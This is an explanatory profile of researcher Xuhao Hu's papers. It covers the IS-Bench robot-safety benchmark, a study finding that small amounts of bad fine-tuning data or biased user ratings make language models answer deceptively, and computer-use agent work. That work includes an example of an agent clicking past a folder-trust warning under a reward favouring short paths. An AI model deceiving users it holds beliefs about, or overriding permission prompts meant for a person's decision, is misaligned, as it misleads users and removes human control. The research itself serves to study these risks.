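In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a different dataset of implicitly harmful pairs and found that text can also dominate inside a model. They trained a small classifier to detect this kind of harm from the internal activity of Qwen3.5-9B. The classifier gave the harmful pairs an average probability of 0.812 with the image present and 0.824 with the text alone.

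## What has Hu worked on since VLSBench?

VLSBench tested whether a model could notice danger in one picture and answer one question safely. Hu's next two safety papers study cases where a single answer is less informative. One has a simulated household robot carry out a multi-step task, and the other compares a model's answers to a question with and without pressure to lie. Hu has also contributed to two large team reports and, more recently, has worked mostly on making agents and diffusion language models more capable.

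### IS-Bench: checking safety at each step

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests multimodal models as planners for a household robot. The paper came out in June 2025, and the AI conference AAAI accepted it for 2026. Hu is one of three equal first authors and has not described an individual contribution.

Suppose someone tells the robot to put an apple on a plate. The plate is in a closed cupboard, so the robot can't see that it is stained until it opens the door. A safe robot wipes the plate before putting the apple on it, while an unsafe one puts the apple on the dirty plate and wipes it afterwards. Both finish with an apple on a clean plate, so both would pass a test based only on the final scene.

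Lu and colleagues therefore tie each safety condition to a risky action. Some conditions must be met before the action, such as the plate being clean before the apple touches it. Others must be met afterwards, such as the stove being turned off after use. The simulator checks these conditions directly, so the main scores, unlike in VLSBench, don't depend on a language model's judgment.

The benchmark has 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 safety risks. GPT-4o generated safety principles based on an existing set of household tasks, and people removed the principles that were very rare or hard to simulate. The team then looked for risks already present in the tasks and added new ones, such as a bottle of oil on the stove. People ran a reference plan for each task to confirm that the robot could complete it safely.

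In the table below, "general reminder" is a prompt instruction for the model to consider possible hazards, and "safety reasoning" is an instruction to list the risks and then plan around them.

| Model | Completed, general reminder | Completed safely, general reminder | Completed, safety reasoning | Completed safely, safety reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 33.8% | 53.8% | 33.8% |
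| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 52.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 38.8% | 56.3% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.5% | 27.3% | 49.1% | 29.8% |

With safety reasoning, the share of GPT-4o's completed tasks that were safe rose from 42% to 63%, but only because it completed far fewer tasks. The number it completed safely did not increase. Gemini 2.5 Pro did benefit, with little downside, while Claude did worse on both measures.

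These differences are based on fewer tasks than the benchmark's 161. No whole number of successes out of 161 gives 81.3%, but 65 out of 80 does, and all the commercial models' completion scores in the table fit a total of 80. If that was the total, Gemini's gain was eight tasks.

The models were much better at making things safe after a risky action than at preventing danger beforehand. With the general reminder, GPT-4o met 81.5% of the conditions that applied after a risky action but only 16.7% of those that applied before one. When the prompt listed the exact safety conditions, it completed 67.5% of tasks safely, so it could often plan around a hazard once the prompt identified it.

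IS-Bench also applies the idea of visual leakage to written descriptions of a scene. If a description of the kitchen mentions "a plate covered with stains", the model doesn't need to notice the stains itself. Lu and colleagues cite VLSBench on this point and give the models camera images instead. In a separate experiment, they added an accurate description of the initial scene to see how much it would help. Models then completed more tasks safely and met more of the conditions that applied before a risky action. The gain was smaller for conditions that applied afterwards, probably because a model can tell from its own list of past actions that the stove is still on.

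The team sees this as a sign of possible leakage. Another explanation is that the models had trouble making out objects in the simulator's images. When the team drew boxes around the visible objects, the share of risks that Gemini 2.5 Pro identified before planning rose from 47.8% to 65.7%. A box shows where an object is without revealing that it is dangerous, so poor perception probably explains some of the failures.

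Unlike VLSBench, IS-Bench doesn't reward a model for refusing everything, because a robot that does nothing completes no tasks and has a safe completion rate of zero. The separate score for safety conditions is easier to misread because it counts only the conditions that the robot's actions trigger. When its prompt listed the exact conditions, Qwen2.5-VL-32B met 100% of the triggered conditions that applied before a risky action, but it completed fewer than 2% of its tasks.

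The simulator also leaves out people. Only the robot changes the scene, so it never encounters a child running past the stove or someone moving the oil bottle. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Dishonesty after fine-tuning on bad examples

Hu is the first author of *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, October 2025), which examines whether emergent misalignment extends to dishonesty. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after someone fine-tunes a model on bad examples from a narrow domain. Betley and colleagues described it in early 2025, after training on insecure code led models to behave badly in unrelated conversations. The ACL Anthology page *Xuhao Hu* lists Hu's paper in the Findings of ACL 2026.

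A model can say something false because it doesn't know better. To separate this from dishonesty, the team used tests that compare what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked normally. Let x be the normal question, x′ a version with pressure added, M the model and b its belief. The model is dishonest under pressure if

M(x′) ≠ M(x), where M(x) = b

In the paper's example, the model has information that a product is under investigation for harmful substances, but tells a customer that the product is healthy. "Belief" here means little more than the answer the model gives when it has no reason to lie. The team measured this kind of dishonesty with the MASK benchmark, where a higher score means more honesty.

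A second benchmark, DeceptionBench, also looks at the model's written reasoning. It counts an answer as deceptive if the reasoning matches the model's belief but the final answer contradicts it. Here, a lower score is better.

In the first experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B directly on insecure code, wrong mathematics or bad medical advice. After training on insecure code, its honesty score on MASK's disinformation questions fell from 71.2 to 36.8. On questions about providing facts, it scored 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics and 56.9 after training on correct mathematics. Training on wrong mathematics did not lower its score on the disinformation questions.

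The DeceptionBench results were also mixed. The deception rate was 34.46% after severely wrong medical advice and 22.16% after good advice. But after severely insecure code it was 26.79%, almost the same as the original model's 26.94%. Code with subtler flaws produced a higher rate, 31.61%.

**A small amount of bad data.** The second experiment is closer to an accident that could happen to a developer. The team mixed bad medical answers into an ordinary dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. The paper's main result is that 1% bad data cut honesty by more than 20%. This was true of Qwen2.5-7B, whose score on the factual questions fell by about 25% relative to the original model, but Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by only 8%.

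Comparing Llama with the original model may understate the effect of the bad data, because training on the ordinary data also changed Llama's honesty. With 2% bad data, Llama's honesty score was about 10% below the original model's but around 40% below that of a model trained only on the ordinary data. The second comparison is better because it isolates the effect of the bad examples.

Llama's results on DeceptionBench were less worrying. Its deception rate was 25.70% with no bad data, 21.11% with 5%, 30.56% with 30% and 26.70% with 50%. Qwen's rate rose more steadily, from 18.89% with no bad data to 22.78% with 2% and 26.26% with 20%. Neither model became clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or programming, so a developer who tested only those abilities could miss the change.

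The third experiment simulated an assistant that learns from its users' ratings. GPT-5 wrote 50 therapy scenarios, and other models turned them into about 20,000 users and opening messages. One user was an office worker with a history of alcoholism who felt a strong urge to binge drink. Llama-3.1-8B played the therapist, while GPT-4o-mini played the users and rated the responses. Some users were benign, and others had biased views about what they wanted from the therapist.

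The team then trained Llama on the 10,000 highest-rated conversations. In another version, it used KTO, a preference-training method, with the highest-rated conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated as bad ones. The deception rates were as follows.

| Share of biased users | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.93% | 27.93% |
| 10% | 30.51% | 31.10% |
| 20% | 28.84% | 30.18% |
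| 50% | 33.52% | 31.52% |
| 100% | 36.52% | 32.17% |

The paper presents the 10% result as a warning that a small minority of biased users can make a model more deceptive. With supervised fine-tuning, though, the rise is under three points, and most of it disappears when 20% of users are biased. The effect is clearer when at least half the users are biased.

The totals for 0% and 20% biased users also disagree with the scores for the five types of deception in the same table. Those scores imply 52 deceptive answers out of 180 with no biased users, 54 out of 177 with 10% and 49 out of 176 with 20%. The two totals would then be about 28.9% and 27.8%, and this column would give almost no evidence that having 10% biased users made a difference.

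In the 0% row, the preference-training results match the supervised results in every category, so the team probably used the same model for both. If so, the rise to 31.10% in the preference-training column may partly reflect the change in training method.

The MASK results give the claim more support. When only 5% of users were biased, the honesty score on factual questions fell from 47.81 to 44.89 with supervised fine-tuning and from 48.00 to 41.4 with preference training.

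Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they covered few kinds of bad data, used mainly two small models and tested only instruction-following datasets in the second experiment. They also say simulated users can't capture the full variety of real ones. A study with real people would be the natural next step, but they expect it to be expensive, and recruiting biased users would raise privacy problems.

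They suggest that developers could filter their training data more strictly or use steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity while it produces an answer. Filtering would have to remove nearly all the bad data if 1% is enough to affect some models.

### Contributions to two team reports

Hu also contributed to two large reports from the Shanghai laboratory in July 2025. *SafeWork-R1* describes a multimodal reasoning model and a training method intended to improve safety and general ability together. Hu reports working on its multimodal reward models, which score responses for safety and helpfulness. Reinforcement learning uses these scores to adjust the main model. Hu's earlier work on MD-Judge was similar, but its scores only measured a model's behaviour.

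The other report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, examines advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and self-replication. Hu says he was a core contributor on risk analysis but does not specify which risks. Deception is a plausible guess, since the report covers it and the dishonesty paper cites the report three months later. The conclusions of both reports are their teams', not Hu's alone.

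### Training diffusion language models

*DARE* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared software framework for training and testing diffusion language models. Hu is one of three equal first authors. The paper dates from April 2026, when Hu was already at Alibaba, but it lists Hu under Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan.

Researchers had published many reinforcement-learning methods for these models, each with its own code and tests, so a better score might come from the software rather than the method. Yang and colleagues used the framework to run the methods with the same settings.

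No method did best on every task. With the model LLaDA-8B, CJ-GRPO did best on school mathematics problems, raising the score from 76.5 to 85.6, while VRPO did best on programming and BGPO on Sudoku. CJ-GRPO comes from an earlier paper by Yang, Hu and two others, but the comparison did not simply favour it.

The tests cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, planning and programming, but not safety. The framework supports preference training, which developers could use to make models safer.

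### Computer-use agents at Alibaba

At Tongyi Lab, Hu has worked on agents that operate phones and computers. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced GUI-Owl-1.5, a family of models that read screenshots and then click, type or call other software. The best version completed 56.5% of tasks on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work.

Hu reports working on combining clicking with software tools, on training environments, and on critics that assess an agent's actions. Hu's home page also lists Hu as a "core contributor", but the paper appears to mark only five people that way, and Hu is not one of them.

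*ToolCUA*, released in May 2026 with Hu as joint first author, addresses how an agent should choose between clicks and tools. An agent can change a whole spreadsheet column with one tool call or many clicks. Having both options can lower an agent's success rate. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell from 61.9% to 48.4% when it could use tools as well as the screen.

To teach a model when to switch, the team used other models to rewrite 10,000 recordings of ordinary computer use, replacing some sequences of clicks with imaginary tool calls. It fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on these, then used reinforcement learning, first on the moments of switching and then on whole tasks. The reward in the last stage was

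R = R_format + R_accuracy + 0.4 × R_tool + 0.2 × R_length

The third term rewards using tools on tasks where they help and avoiding them elsewhere. The fourth gives more credit for shorter solutions. Both apply only if the agent completes the task.

The trained model completed 46.85% of tasks on OSWorld-MCP, a version of OSWorld with tools, compared with 28.23% for the original model. It scored 3.9 points higher with tools than without them.

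Neither project reports a safety benchmark. The "refusal" score that Xu and colleagues report measures whether a model recognises that the item it has to find is not on the screen. Their suggestion to run the smaller models on the user's own device for privacy is a design choice, not a test result.

The main tests have the same gap that IS-Bench was built to fix. In Xu and colleagues' live tests, success depends only on whether the agent reaches the final goal. An agent that deleted a file and later restored it could pass, much like the robot that wiped the plate too late.

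The ToolCUA reward adds to this concern, because stopping to ask the user for permission would make the path longer. In one example in *ToolCUA*, the agent clicks "I trust the authors" to give a folder permissions in a code editor. The task required this and it is harmless in a test environment, but on a personal computer the warning exists so that a person can decide whether to trust the folder.

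ToolCUA's ethics statement acknowledges such risks, including unauthorised actions, accidental changes to data, and exposure to private information on the screen. It recommends permission limits, activity logs and human confirmation for important actions, but the experiments measure only task success, tool use and number of steps. The team had a suitable safety test available in RiOSWorld, whose first author, Jingyi Yang, also co-authored ToolCUA.

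ToolCUA was the newest of the nine papers on Hu's Hugging Face page, *Xuhao Hu*, in June 2026. In August, *Qwen-CUA* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presented another Alibaba computer-use agent. Its core contributors include both of Hu's mentors at Tongyi Lab, but not Hu. Hu may still have had a smaller part, since the home page mentions work on mobile agents for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models.
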